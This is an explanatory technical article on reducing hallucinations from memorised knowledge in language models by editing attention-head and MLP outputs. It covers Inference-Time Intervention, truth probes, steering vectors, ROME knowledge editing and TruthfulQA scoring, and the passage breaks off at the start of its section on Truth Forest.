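# Reducing Hallucinations from Memorised Knowledge by Editing MLP and Attention-Head Outputs in Language Models

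## What is a hallucination from memorised knowledge, and where in the model can one intervene?

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Training on a large amount of text stores many facts in its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. These facts are the model's *parametric knowledge*, which it can later recall without consulting a document. Recall sometimes fails, and the failure is usually hard to notice because the model still produces a fluent sentence, even though it is false. Researchers call such statements hallucinations.

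Some methods for reducing hallucinations retrain the model or supply it with documents. Others leave the trained model unchanged and edit the vectors that its internal components compute as it generates each token. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) shifts the outputs of selected attention heads. Two later methods, Truth Forest and TruthX, aim to improve the direction of the shift or to shift other components, and the WACK study compares the components.

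Models newer than those on which researchers developed these methods still hallucinate. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 leads in late 2026 with 79% of questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It therefore guessed on more than half of the questions it didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, at their best settings, guess on only 4% of the questions they don't get right. This rate can fall quickly from one model to the next. On an earlier version of the questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

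### One question, asked twice

*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "Who is the chief scientist of OpenAI?" as an example. The correct answer at the time was Jakub Pachocki, but models with older training data were liable to answer Ilya Sutskever.

A *parametric hallucination* is a false statement that the model makes when it answers from parametric knowledge. An example is the answer "Ilya Sutskever" when someone asks the question *closed-book*, with no supporting text in the prompt. A *contextual hallucination* is a statement that the text in the prompt contradicts or does not support. The model makes this kind of error if someone asks the same question *open-book*, pasting in a news item that names Pachocki, and it still answers "Ilya Sutskever". *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studies contextual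 hallucinations in which the model answers wrongly even though the correct facts are in the prompt.

Faithfulness to a source and factual correctness can conflict if the pasted news item is out of date. A model that copies "Sutskever" from it is faithful to the source but factually wrong. If the model instead answers "Pachocki" from memory, the answer is correct, but the passage doesn't support it, so it is still a contextual hallucination by the definition above. Huang (2026) opens *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, with a case of this kind to argue that factual correctness and faithfulness to a source need to be measured separately.

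Parametric hallucinations also have more than one cause. If the training text ended before Pachocki's appointment, the right answer is missing from the weights. In other cases the weights hold the answer, but ordinary generation fails to produce it. Li and colleagues address only the second kind, mistakes where the model "in a certain sense" knows better, and the later methods have the same restriction.

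Huang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about how large the second category is. They collected more than ten thousand questions that each of three open models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B) had answered wrongly, sampled about two thousand per model, and asked about the same facts in other wordings. The models got some of the reworded questions right. Some of these correct answers must have been luck, since the rewordings included yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but the result suggests that a single wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks the fact.

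### What one layer computes

To intervene in the computation one needs to know what there is to change. Current language models are *transformers*, which consist of a stack of layers with the same design. The model first turns each token of the text into a vector. Each layer then adds something to that vector, and the running total is the *residual stream*. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write

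$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x$ is the residual stream, $a$ comes from the layer's attention block and $m$ from its MLP. (The equation omits normalisation and constant terms.) After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention comes first, and it is the only part of a layer that moves information from one token to another. It consists of many *heads* working in parallel; LLaMA-2-7B, a common test model in this literature, has 1,024 of them across its layers. Each head $h$ computes *attention weights* $A_{ij}$, positive numbers that add up to one and determine how much the head reads at token $i$ from each token $j$ up to that point. It then takes the weighted average of short vectors $v_j$, which it has computed from those tokens:

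$$z_i^{\ell,h} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{\ell,h}\, v_j^{\ell,h} \qquad\qquad a_i^{\ell} = \sum_{h} W_O^{\ell,h}\, z_i^{\ell,h}$$

The vector $z$ is the *attention-head output*. It has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so a matrix $W_O$ projects it back up to the stream's width. The sum of these projections over all heads in the layer is the *attention-block output* $a$.

The MLP, or feed-forward network, comes next. It processes each token separately. It multiplies the sum $x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell}$ by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce the *MLP output* $m$.

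Every quantity in these equations is a place where one could read or write, and researchers have tried most of them.

| Point in the layer | Symbol | Work that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | $A$ | Lookback Lens reads them, and does not alter them |
| Attention-head output | $z$ | Inference-Time Intervention and Truth Forest shift it; WACK tests it |
| Attention-block output | $a$ | TruthX edits it; WACK tests it |
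| MLP output | $m$ | TruthX edits it; WACK tests it |
| Residual stream | $x$ | Earlier editing methods changed it after the MLP |

Unlike the other papers here, Lookback Lens addresses contextual hallucination. Its central measure, the lookback ratio, compares a head's attention to the supplied text with its attention to the words the model has just generated.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the immediate effect of an edit is easy to calculate. Adding a vector $\delta$ to one head's output changes the stream by $W_O\,\delta$. The later effects are much harder to predict. The MLP in the same layer receives a different input, later heads compute different attention weights, and the final prediction depends on the original shift plus all the changes it causes in the rest of the network. Whether the edit affects the MLP in the same layer depends on the architecture. In GPT-J,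 an older open model, a layer's attention block and MLP run in parallel, so editing a head affects MLPs only in later layers.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

Knowing where in the model facts come from would make it easier to choose among these intervention points. The standard account dates from 2022 and 2023 and is based on experiments with models that are very small by today's standards.

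Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a procedure they call causal tracing. For example, a GPT model completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They first ran the model normally and saved all its internal vectors. In a second run, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which obscured the subject and lowered the probability of "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one saved vector, at a single token and layer, and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

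Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the answer. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers output what the model has stored about a subject when given its complete name, and that attention in higher layers copies this information to the end of the prompt.

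Geva and colleagues went at the question from the opposite side, by deleting things. They worked with about 1,200 queries each for GPT-2 and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", for which the answer is "Apple". Their account has an order to it:

1. In the early layers, MLPs enrich the vector at the last token of the subject with many of its attributes. When the authors zeroed the early MLP outputs at that token in GPT-2, the share of subject-related words among the 50 that the vector most strongly favoured fell by about 88%. Zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%.
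2. The relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt. Blocking the last token's attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%.
3. In the middle and upper layers, heads at the last token attend to the enriched subject and pull out the one attribute the relation calls for. Blocking their view of the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%.

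In GPT-2, the answer was the top word in at least one layer's attention-block output for 68.2% of the queries, and in at least one layer's MLP output for 31.3%.

The two papers disagree about what the heads do in that last step. In the earlier account, they copy information. But Geva and colleagues found that, just before extraction, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th among the words that the subject's vector favoured, so the heads must do a lot of selecting. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2, they also found a head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. Facts seem to be stored in both heads and MLPs, which is one reason why it is reasonable to try editing the outputs of either.

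There are reasons to be cautious about using this account to choose where to edit. Geva and colleagues kept only the queries that their models answered correctly, so they describe successful recall, and a hallucination might arise at any of the steps or somewhere else entirely. The account may also be partly specific to GPT-type models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in those models but reports that in Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, factual associations concentrate more in attention. Geva and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Peter Hase and others, who could change a stored fact by editing weights in places other than those where tracing had located it. Separate experiments are therefore needed to find where an edit works, even when tracing has located the fact.

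### Probes and steering vectors

Most of the methods start by looking for a trace of truth in the internal vectors. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier. One feeds the model many questions with answers attached, some true and some false, records the vector $h$ at some chosen point (one head's output, say) for each, and fits a weight vector $\theta$ so that

$$p(\text{true}) = \operatorname{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot h)$$

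comes out high for the true answers and low for the false ones. Accuracy on answers outside the training set then measures how well that point in the network separates true from false. With one probe per head, a researcher can rank all the heads in the model.

A *steering vector* goes from reading to writing. It is a vector that one adds to an internal vector while the model generates text. A simple way to get one is to average the internal vectors for true answers, average those for false answers, and subtract. The result is the *mass-mean direction*. The edit is then

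$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}})$$

and $\alpha$, the *intervention strength*, scales it. In the basic form the addition happens afresh for every token the model generates. Some methods scale the direction differently or make the shift depend on $h$, but this is the core of the idea.

A good probe does not guarantee a good steering vector. The probe shows that some feature of the vector correlates with truth, but not that the rest of the network uses that feature. The feature might only have accompanied truth in the examples, such as the form of the sentence, in which case steering with it would change the style of the answer but not its accuracy. Huang's review lists controls that help rule this out: matched statements with the labels reversed, paraphrases that keep the fact but change the wording, and shifts of equal size in a random direction. The random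 shift is probably the most informative, because any sufficiently large disturbance will change a model's answers, and some of the changed answers will be better by accident.

### Changing an output, or rewriting the weights

*Knowledge editing*, an older method related to steering, also targets what a model has memorised. It changes the weights themselves to replace one particular fact. An edit keeps the fact's subject and relation but replaces its object. For example, (OpenAI, chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) becomes (OpenAI, chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki).

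Meng and colleagues' own method, ROME, shows what this involves. They treat the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a lookup table in which a key vector stands for a subject and the matching value vector for what the model has stored about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes a key $k_*$, by averaging the MLP's internal vector at the end of the subject's name over a number of short random lead-ins. It then searches for a value $v_*$ which, in place of the normal MLP output at that token, makes the model say "Paris", with a penalty if the model's general description of the subject drifts. Finally it changes the matrix so that the new key retrieves the new value and the other entries move as little as possible:

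$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} \quad\text{such that}\quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and $\Lambda$ is a vector proportional to the gap between the old matrix's output for $k_*$ and the desired output. The edit gives the model an association it did not have before.

A truth direction can't supply a missing fact. It is an average over hundreds of questions on unrelated subjects, which removes most of what is particular to any one question. Steering adds the same vector whether the question is about OpenAI or the Space Needle, so the vector doesn't favour the name Pachocki over any other. It can shift probability among continuations that the weights already make fairly likely, and may make the right answer the most likely one if it is among them. Otherwise, the best one can hope for is that the model admits it doesn't know.

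A vector can carry a fact, as ROME's $v_*$ does. But ROME has to build $v_*$ for one specific subject, and the user has to know the right answer beforehand.

A constant shift to a head's output adds a constant to the residual stream. Li and colleagues point out that this constant can be stored once in the model's bias terms, after which the edited model runs with almost no extra computation. Strictly speaking, this is also a weight edit, so the two kinds of intervention do not differ in whether weights change. However, this edit applies to every question and inserts no fact.

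The evidence for knowledge editing has weakened. Huang and colleagues noticed that the standard tests never checked whether the model was wrong before editing. On three common datasets, Llama2-7B already got between 37% and 61% of the questions right before editing, and ROME raised all three scores above 95%. When they tested only on answers they had verified as wrong, a fine-tuning method that had scored close to 100% on the old tests corrected only around 60% on two of the three models. The score of MEMIT, a relative of ROME, fell similarly. Stating the new fact in the prompt corrected more errors than any of the methods that rewrote weights. Most of the edits did little to improve answers to reworded versions of the question, or made those answers worse.

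### TruthfulQA and its scores

Almost every method in this line of work reports results on *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. A typical question is "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The largest GPT-3 model's answer was that you would have seven years of bad luck. The smallest model's output was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

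The benchmark targets *imitative falsehoods*, which Lin and colleagues define as false statements that a model makes because it has learned its training text well. They contrast these with gaps in learning, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (it is 152,643). They wrote candidate questions, tried them on GPT-3, and removed the ones it consistently got right. This left 437, and they added 380 similar questions without testing them. In 2021, larger models in a family generally did worse than smaller ones, as one would expect if the errors come from imitation.

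This makes TruthfulQA a fairly easy test for steering. The training text contains the truth about broken mirrors as well as the superstition, so there is a good chance that the model has learned the correct answer. It may not have learned the obscure facts that AA-Omniscience covers, so a gain on TruthfulQA is weak evidence of a gain on AA-Omniscience.

An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, and as informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. The scores *True* and *Info* are the percentages of truthful and informative answers. "No comment" counts as truthful, so a model that gave that reply to all 817 questions would score 100% on True. Steering a model towards truth could easily make it refuse more often, which True alone would not penalise. The main score, *True\*Info*, is the product of the two percentages, so a model that always declines to comment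 scores zero.

However, the product of the true and informative rates can differ from the share of answers that are both. The best model in the original paper was GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. Human judges rated 58% of its answers true, but only 21% both true and informative. Another 42% were false and informative, so 63% were informative overall. The product of 58% and 63% is about 37%, well above the 21% of answers that a user would want. The gap is widest when a model's true answers are mostly evasions. For comparison, the human participant's answers were 94% true and 87% both true and informative.

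For the same reason, it helps to look at the components of the score as well as the total. Huang's review gives the example of DoLa, a method that compares predictions from different layers of the model. On LLaMA-33B, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%, entirely because informativeness rose from 69.0% to 92.4%. Truthfulness fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

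Human judging is expensive, so later papers mostly follow Lin and colleagues' approach of fine-tuning one language model to label answers true or false and another to label them informative or not. In the original paper, the truth judge agreed with human ratings 90% to 96% of the time on answers from models left out of its training data. Li and colleagues compared these judges with their own blind human ratings and found that the judges slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness.

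There is also a multiple-choice version, in which the model writes nothing. Each question comes with a set of true and false reference answers, and the evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each. Lin and colleagues originally scored the share of total probability that went to the true answers. Li and colleagues report a simpler score, now called *MC1*, which is the percentage of questions on which the model ranks the true answer first. A model can't raise this score just by refusing more often, except on the few questions where "I have no comment" is the reference answer.

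## How does shifting attention-head outputs make answers more truthful?

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) adds a fixed vector to the outputs of a few dozen attention heads each time the model generates a token. Li and colleagues developed it on LLaMA-7B, an open model from early 2023 with 1,024 heads. They were motivated by a gap of about 40 percentage points between how accurately probes on the model's internal vectors recognised true answers and how often the model wrote them. Their forum post announcing the method reports a larger gap, with 83% accuracy for the best probe and 30% for the model's own answers. If the model already separates true from false internally, pushing its vectors towards "true" while it writes might make its answers more truthful.

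### The gap between knowing and telling

Those two percentages come from different tasks. A probe only has to accept or reject an existing answer, and guessing would make it right about half the time. The model has to find a true answer among all the sentences it could write. The probe may also reject a wrong answer because it detects that the model is uncertain, even if the model couldn't produce the right one.

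Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put knowing and telling on the same scale. For a question $q$, take a set $A$ of correct answers and a set $B$ of plausible wrong ones, and let $S$ be any way of using the model to score an answer. Their measure of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big]$$

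The score can be external, such as the probability that the model generates the answer or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also be internal, computed by a linear probe on the model's hidden state. The model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than every external score.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking by probability put the correct answer first in three of them, while the probe did so in all eight.

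The comparison covered about 1,700 questions and three open models, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question, by a relative 40% on average. This advantage depended heavily on the model, at 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama-3-8B. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Steering would also have trouble with these cases, because it favours answers that are already fairly likely.

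Some of what a probe finds can also be read from the model's output scores. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered yes every time and scored 50%, because half of the conclusions were valid. A probe ranked valid conclusions above corrupted ones 96% of the time, and the difference between the model's output scores for YES and NO did so 89% of the time. The model always answered yes because this difference was always positive, and moving only the cutoff above zero raised accuracy to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's ranking was less than one percentage point better than that of the output scores.

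Villuri and colleagues worked with synthetic logic problems, so their result may not carry over to factual recall. Their second finding is more worrying for ITI. When the models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness about as well as probes or better. The true reference answers in TruthfulQA often debunk something ("Nothing in particular happens if…"), so they may read differently from the false ones, and a probe could rely on that difference. A classifier trained on the answer text alone could test this.

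### From probes to a shift

Li and colleagues turned TruthfulQA's reference answers into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. They ran LLaMA-7B on every pair and recorded each head's output at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole answer. They then trained one probe per head to predict the label, using four fifths of the pairs. On the remaining fifth, the most accurate probe reached 83.3%.

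Chance can't explain a figure this high, even for the best of 1,024 probes. With roughly 1,200 validation pairs, a probe that guessed at random would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the best of 1,024 such probes would reach only about 55%. Some of the later experiments used much smaller samples, so chance probably had more influence on which heads ranked highest.

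The next step is to rank the heads by validation accuracy and keep the top $K$. Each selected head needs a vector $\theta$ of length one that points from false towards true, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the head's outputs along that direction. During generation, ITI changes the output $z$ of every selected head to

$$z' = z + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

and leaves the other heads alone. The factor $\sigma$ is there because some heads vary much more than others. With it, one value of $\alpha$ moves every selected head by the same number of its own standard deviations. No theory says what $K$ and $\alpha$ should be, so Li and colleagues tried a range of values. For LLaMA-7B they settled on 48 heads, fewer than 5% of the total, and $\alpha = 15$.

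For an example, take a head with only two dimensions (in LLaMA-7B, each has 128). Let $z = (1, -2)$, $\theta = (0.6, 0.8)$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 15$. The shift is $15 \times 0.5 = 7.5$ units along $\theta$, which gives

$$z' = (1, -2) + 7.5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1, -2) + (4.5, 6) = (5.5, 4)$$

The shift moves the head's position along the truth direction from $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-2) = -1$ to 6.5. Its position at right angles to $\theta$ stays at 2, so the shift preserves whatever the head encodes there, at least until later layers process the result.

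If the head's outputs followed a bell curve, a value fifteen standard deviations from the mean would practically never occur. The shift is also large compared with the distance between true and false answers. If the outputs for each form bell curves of equal width, a probe accuracy of 83% puts their centres about 1.4 standard deviations apart, so ITI moves the head more than ten times the distance from the average false answer to the average true one. For heads with less accurate probes, the ratio is higher. ITI therefore pushes a few heads far outside their normal range, in a direction associated with truth, rather than making the vectors for a false answer resemble those for a true one. The model probably keeps working because more than 95% of its heads are unedited and because each later block rescales its input.

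The probes use activations from the end of a finished answer, but the shift applies at every step of generation, including the first, when there is no answer to evaluate. The same direction may not represent the same thing at both points. Truth Forest tries to reduce this mismatch by collecting its training vectors from more positions in the text.

### Storing the shift in the model

Since the shift is constant, one can store it in the model's bias terms. With the shift included, the attention-block output of layer $\ell$ becomes

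$$a_i^{\ell} = \sum_h W_O^{\ell,h}\,z_i^{\ell,h} + \underbrace{\alpha \sum_{h \in \text{selected}} \sigma^{\ell,h}\, W_O^{\ell,h}\,\theta^{\ell,h}}_{\text{constant}}$$

The second sum is the bias, a constant that the layer always adds. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, the saved numbers take up about 0.14 megabytes.

likenneth has published a Llama-2 chat model edited this way, *honest_llama2_chat_7B*, and jujipotle has published *honest_llama_7B*, which edits the original LLaMA-7B at 48 heads with $\alpha = 15$. Both differ slightly from ITI as Li and colleagues first ran it, because a stored bias also acts while the model reads the prompt, whereas the original method edits only during generation. To reproduce the original method closely, likenneth recommends in the notes to the project's code, *honest_llama*, switching the bias on only after the prompt.

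### Why the probe's own direction is a poor choice

A trained probe classifies using a weight vector, which can also be added as a steering direction. Li and colleagues compared this direction with the mass-mean direction. They tuned $\alpha$ separately for each and used two-fold cross-validation, fitting the method on half of the questions, testing it on the other half, and then swapping the halves.

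| Direction | True*Info (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5 | 0 |
| Random | 31.2 | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 | 0.06 |
| Mass-mean | 42.3 | 0.27 |

Contrast-consistent search, an earlier method, looks for a truth direction without labels. KL divergence measures how much the edit changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary text. Shifting head outputs along the mass-mean direction gained almost 12 points, and shifting them along the probe's direction gained about 4.

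Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, offer an explanation. A probe looks for the direction that best separates the two classes, and to do so it compensates for anything else that varies in the data. Under idealised conditions, the direction that logistic regression finds is

$$\theta_{\text{probe}} \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}})$$

where the two $\mu$ are the class averages and $\Sigma$ describes how the vectors vary within each class. The mass-mean direction is the same expression without $\Sigma^{-1}$.

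A small example shows why that factor does harm when one steers. Suppose that the model represents truth along $(1, 0)$ and some unrelated feature, such as formality, along $(0.6, 0.8)$, and that formality varies a lot among both true and false answers. The best probe ignores formality altogether, which means that it reads along $(0.8, -0.6)$, at right angles to the formality direction. That is ideal for classification. But *adding* this vector is the same as adding 1.25 units of truth and removing 0.75 units of formality, because

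$$(0.8, -0.6) = 1.25 \times (1, 0) - 0.75 \times (0.6, 0.8)$$

Shifting along the probe's direction therefore changes formality, which has nothing to do with truth. The mass-mean direction, which is the difference between the two class averages, is $(1, 0)$ because formality is equally common in both classes and cancels out. If true answers were more formal on average than false ones, the mass-mean direction would include formality too.

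Marks and Tegmark tested this on the residual stream of LLaMA-2 models. Their prompts asked the model to label statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" as TRUE or FALSE. They then shifted a few internal vectors by the distance the probe measured between the averages for true and false statements, and recorded how far the model's preference moved towards the opposite label. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treated false statements like true ones. With directions trained on statements about cities, logistic regression scored 0.13 in the 13-billion-parameter model and the mass-mean direction scored 0.77, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.55 and 0.58 respectively.

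As a control, Marks and Tegmark also computed a mass-mean direction from non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. It classified truth poorly, but as a steering vector in the smaller model it scored 0.70, almost as much as the direction from the city statements. They suggest this may be because the true statements in this test were also the probable ones. Even so, a direction can change whether a model labels a statement true without representing truth.

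### What ITI gained on TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues used two protocols for their main results. For LLaMA-7B, they limited every method to 5% of the questions (about 40, with 300 labelled answers in total) and tested on the rest. For Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned by other groups to follow instructions, they used two-fold cross-validation, so ITI learned from half of the questions each time.

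| Model and method | True (%) | True*Info (%) | MC1 (%) | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 | 30.5 | 25.7 | 2.16 | 0 |
| with fine-tuning | 47.1 | 36.1 | 24.2 | 2.10 | 0.01 |
| with ITI | 49.1 | 43.5 | 25.9 | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| with few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 | – | – |
| with few-shot prompting and ITI | 53.5 | 51.4 | 32.5 | – | – |
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 32.5 | 27.8 | 2.56 | 0 |
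| with ITI | 66.6 | 65.1 | 31.9 | 2.92 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 51.5 | 33.3 | 2.63 | 0 |
| with ITI | 88.6 | 74.0 | 38.9 | 3.36 | 1.41 |

On LLaMA-7B, ITI gained 13 points with about 40 questions and beat fine-tuning on the same data. It did worse than few-shot prompting, which places example questions with good answers before the new question and needs no access to the model's internals. Adding ITI to the prompted model gained another 2 points, but Li and colleagues saw a spread of about 5 points among repeated runs of ITI, so this gain could easily be noise.

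The best-known result is that ITI raised Alpaca's score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The paper's abstract reports this as truthfulness, but the score is True*Info, the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The share of true answers alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. The Alpaca result isn't comparable with the LLaMA-7B result, because ITI had ten times as many questions to learn from with Alpaca.

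All of these scores come from questions closely related to the ones used to find the directions. Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA for models that had seen none of its questions, and they suspected that a model prompted with examples from it would look more truthful than it is on real-world tasks. The same concern applies to ITI, which uses TruthfulQA's answers to choose its heads and directions. The comparison with few-shot prompting is fair because both methods have this advantage, but neither score is a good estimate of how truthful the model is outside TruthfulQA.

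ITI did worse when Li and colleagues shifted all the heads instead of only the most accurate ones. This may be because most heads carry little information about truth. Their estimated directions would then be mostly noise, and a large shift along them would disturb the model without making it more truthful. Li and colleagues also found that a second probe, forced to be at right angles to the first, still did better than chance, so a single direction doesn't capture everything a head encodes about truth. Truth Forest builds on this finding.

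Later attempts have been less encouraging. When Sun (2026) reimplemented ITI on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, the edited model scored 2 points below the unedited one on 100 questions, though the study tried no intervention strength $\alpha$ above 5.

### Refusals and fluency

As the strength of the shift, $\alpha$, grows, True*Info first rises and then falls, because the model gives more and more evasive replies. The True score keeps rising, since evasive replies count as true. Li and colleagues used a prompt that already invited the reply "I have no comment", so the model always had an evasive reply readily available.

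Dividing True*Info by True gives the share of informative answers, which shows how much each model paid:

- LLaMA-7B fell from about 97% informative answers to 89%.
- Alpaca fell from 99% to 98%.
- Vicuna fell from 93% to 84%.

Almost none of Alpaca's gain therefore comes from refusals, and its true answers did double. Refusals explain more of Vicuna's gain, since its share of true answers rose by 33 points but True*Info rose by only 22.5. The fine-tuned LLaMA-7B had the lowest share of informative answers in the comparison, at 77%.

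How much evasion is acceptable depends on the use. A medical service might want a model that declines whenever it is unsure, while someone asking casual questions may prefer one that answers even if it is sometimes wrong. With ITI, one can adjust how often the model evades after training by changing a single number. True*Info can't determine the right balance for a particular use, because it gives equal weight to the shares of truthful and informative answers.

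The edit also makes the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For LLaMA-7B it rose from 2.16 to 2.48, which means the model went from being about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8.7 equally likely tokens to 11.9 with ITI. For Vicuna, this number of equally likely tokens doubled, from about 14 to 29. The loss in prediction is substantial for a method whose appeal is that it changes so little, and it affects all text the model writes, including text that involves no factual question.

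The KL figures also weaken the random-direction control. Shifting along a random direction raised True*Info by less than a point, but it also barely changed the model's predictions, with a KL divergence of 0.02 compared with 0.27 for the mass-mean shift. Both shifts used the same $\alpha$, but the outputs vary less along a random direction, so $\sigma$, and therefore the actual shift, was presumably smaller. The small gain may therefore reflect the size of the shift rather than its direction. A better control would scale the random shift until it changed the model's predictions as much as the mass-mean shift does.

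### Questions from other datasets

Li and colleagues also applied the heads and directions they had found with TruthfulQA, unchanged, to three other question sets that don't target popular misconceptions. Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google, TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, they used GPT-4 to write plausible false answers, then tested whether LLaMA-7B assigned the true answer a higher probability.

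| Dataset | LLaMA-7B (%) | With ITI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6 | 51.3 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| MMLU | 35.7 | 40.1 |

All three scores rose by 1.5 to 5 points. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that ITI does more than fit TruthfulQA. As with MC1, the model can't raise these scores by refusing to answer. But the model only ranks answers that the test supplies, which is closer to the probes' task of telling true answers from false ones than to what a user needs. The results therefore don't show that it would recall more facts when it has to write the answer itself.

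### Truth, or a more careful manner?

Li and colleagues suggest that language models may have an internal representation of how likely something is to be true. They don't claim to know how shifting the attention-head outputs produces better answers, and they don't trace what the later layers do with the shifted vectors.

A reader of Li and colleagues' forum post announcing ITI proposed a different explanation. After looking through the answers, they thought many of the gains came from style, because the edited model sounded humbler and kept closer to the facts. On this view, the shift makes the model imitate a careful person who avoids claims without good evidence, which helps on TruthfulQA because the tempting answer there is usually a myth. The reader also guessed that the automatic judge had mislabelled 10% to 20% of the answers. If the judge scores cautious wording more leniently, a change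 in style would raise the score even when the content is no better.

The two explanations overlap, since a model can imitate a careful person well only if it has some idea which claims are doubtful. But they lead to different expectations. If the shift works by changing the model's manner, it should help most where caution is the right response, and do little for a question like who wrote a particular novel, where the true and false answers are both names.

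With 5% of the questions, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's share of true answers by 17.5 points, but MC1, which measures how often the model ranks the true reference answer first, only rose from 25.7% to 25.9%. Few-shot prompting gave an almost identical share of true answers but raised MC1 to 32.5%. These results are more consistent with a change in how the model answers than with better access to facts. However, Alpaca and Vicuna did gain on MC1, by 4 and 6 points, and the transfer results also point to some real improvement in ranking. Plausibly, ITI both changes how the model answers and improves its access to facts, and the first effect accounts for most of the gain in True*Info on LLaMA-7B.

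## Do better directions or a better choice of heads help?

Two of ITI's choices are easy to question. It learns each direction from the last token of a finished answer, but applies the shift while the model is still writing the answer. It also picks heads by how accurately a linear probe classifies their outputs, but high probe accuracy doesn't show that shifting those heads has a useful effect. Later methods change one or both of these, and some of their experiments vary the two separately.

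### Truth Forest

Because a single direction doesn't capture everything a head encodes about truth, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Truth Forest*, train several probes on each head. They train them in sequence and penalise each new probe for pointing the same way as the earlier ones. For the $k$-th probe of a head, with direction $\theta_k$, the loss is

$$L_k = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda\sum_{j<k}|\theta_k\cdot\theta_j| + \mu\,\|\theta_k\|^2$$

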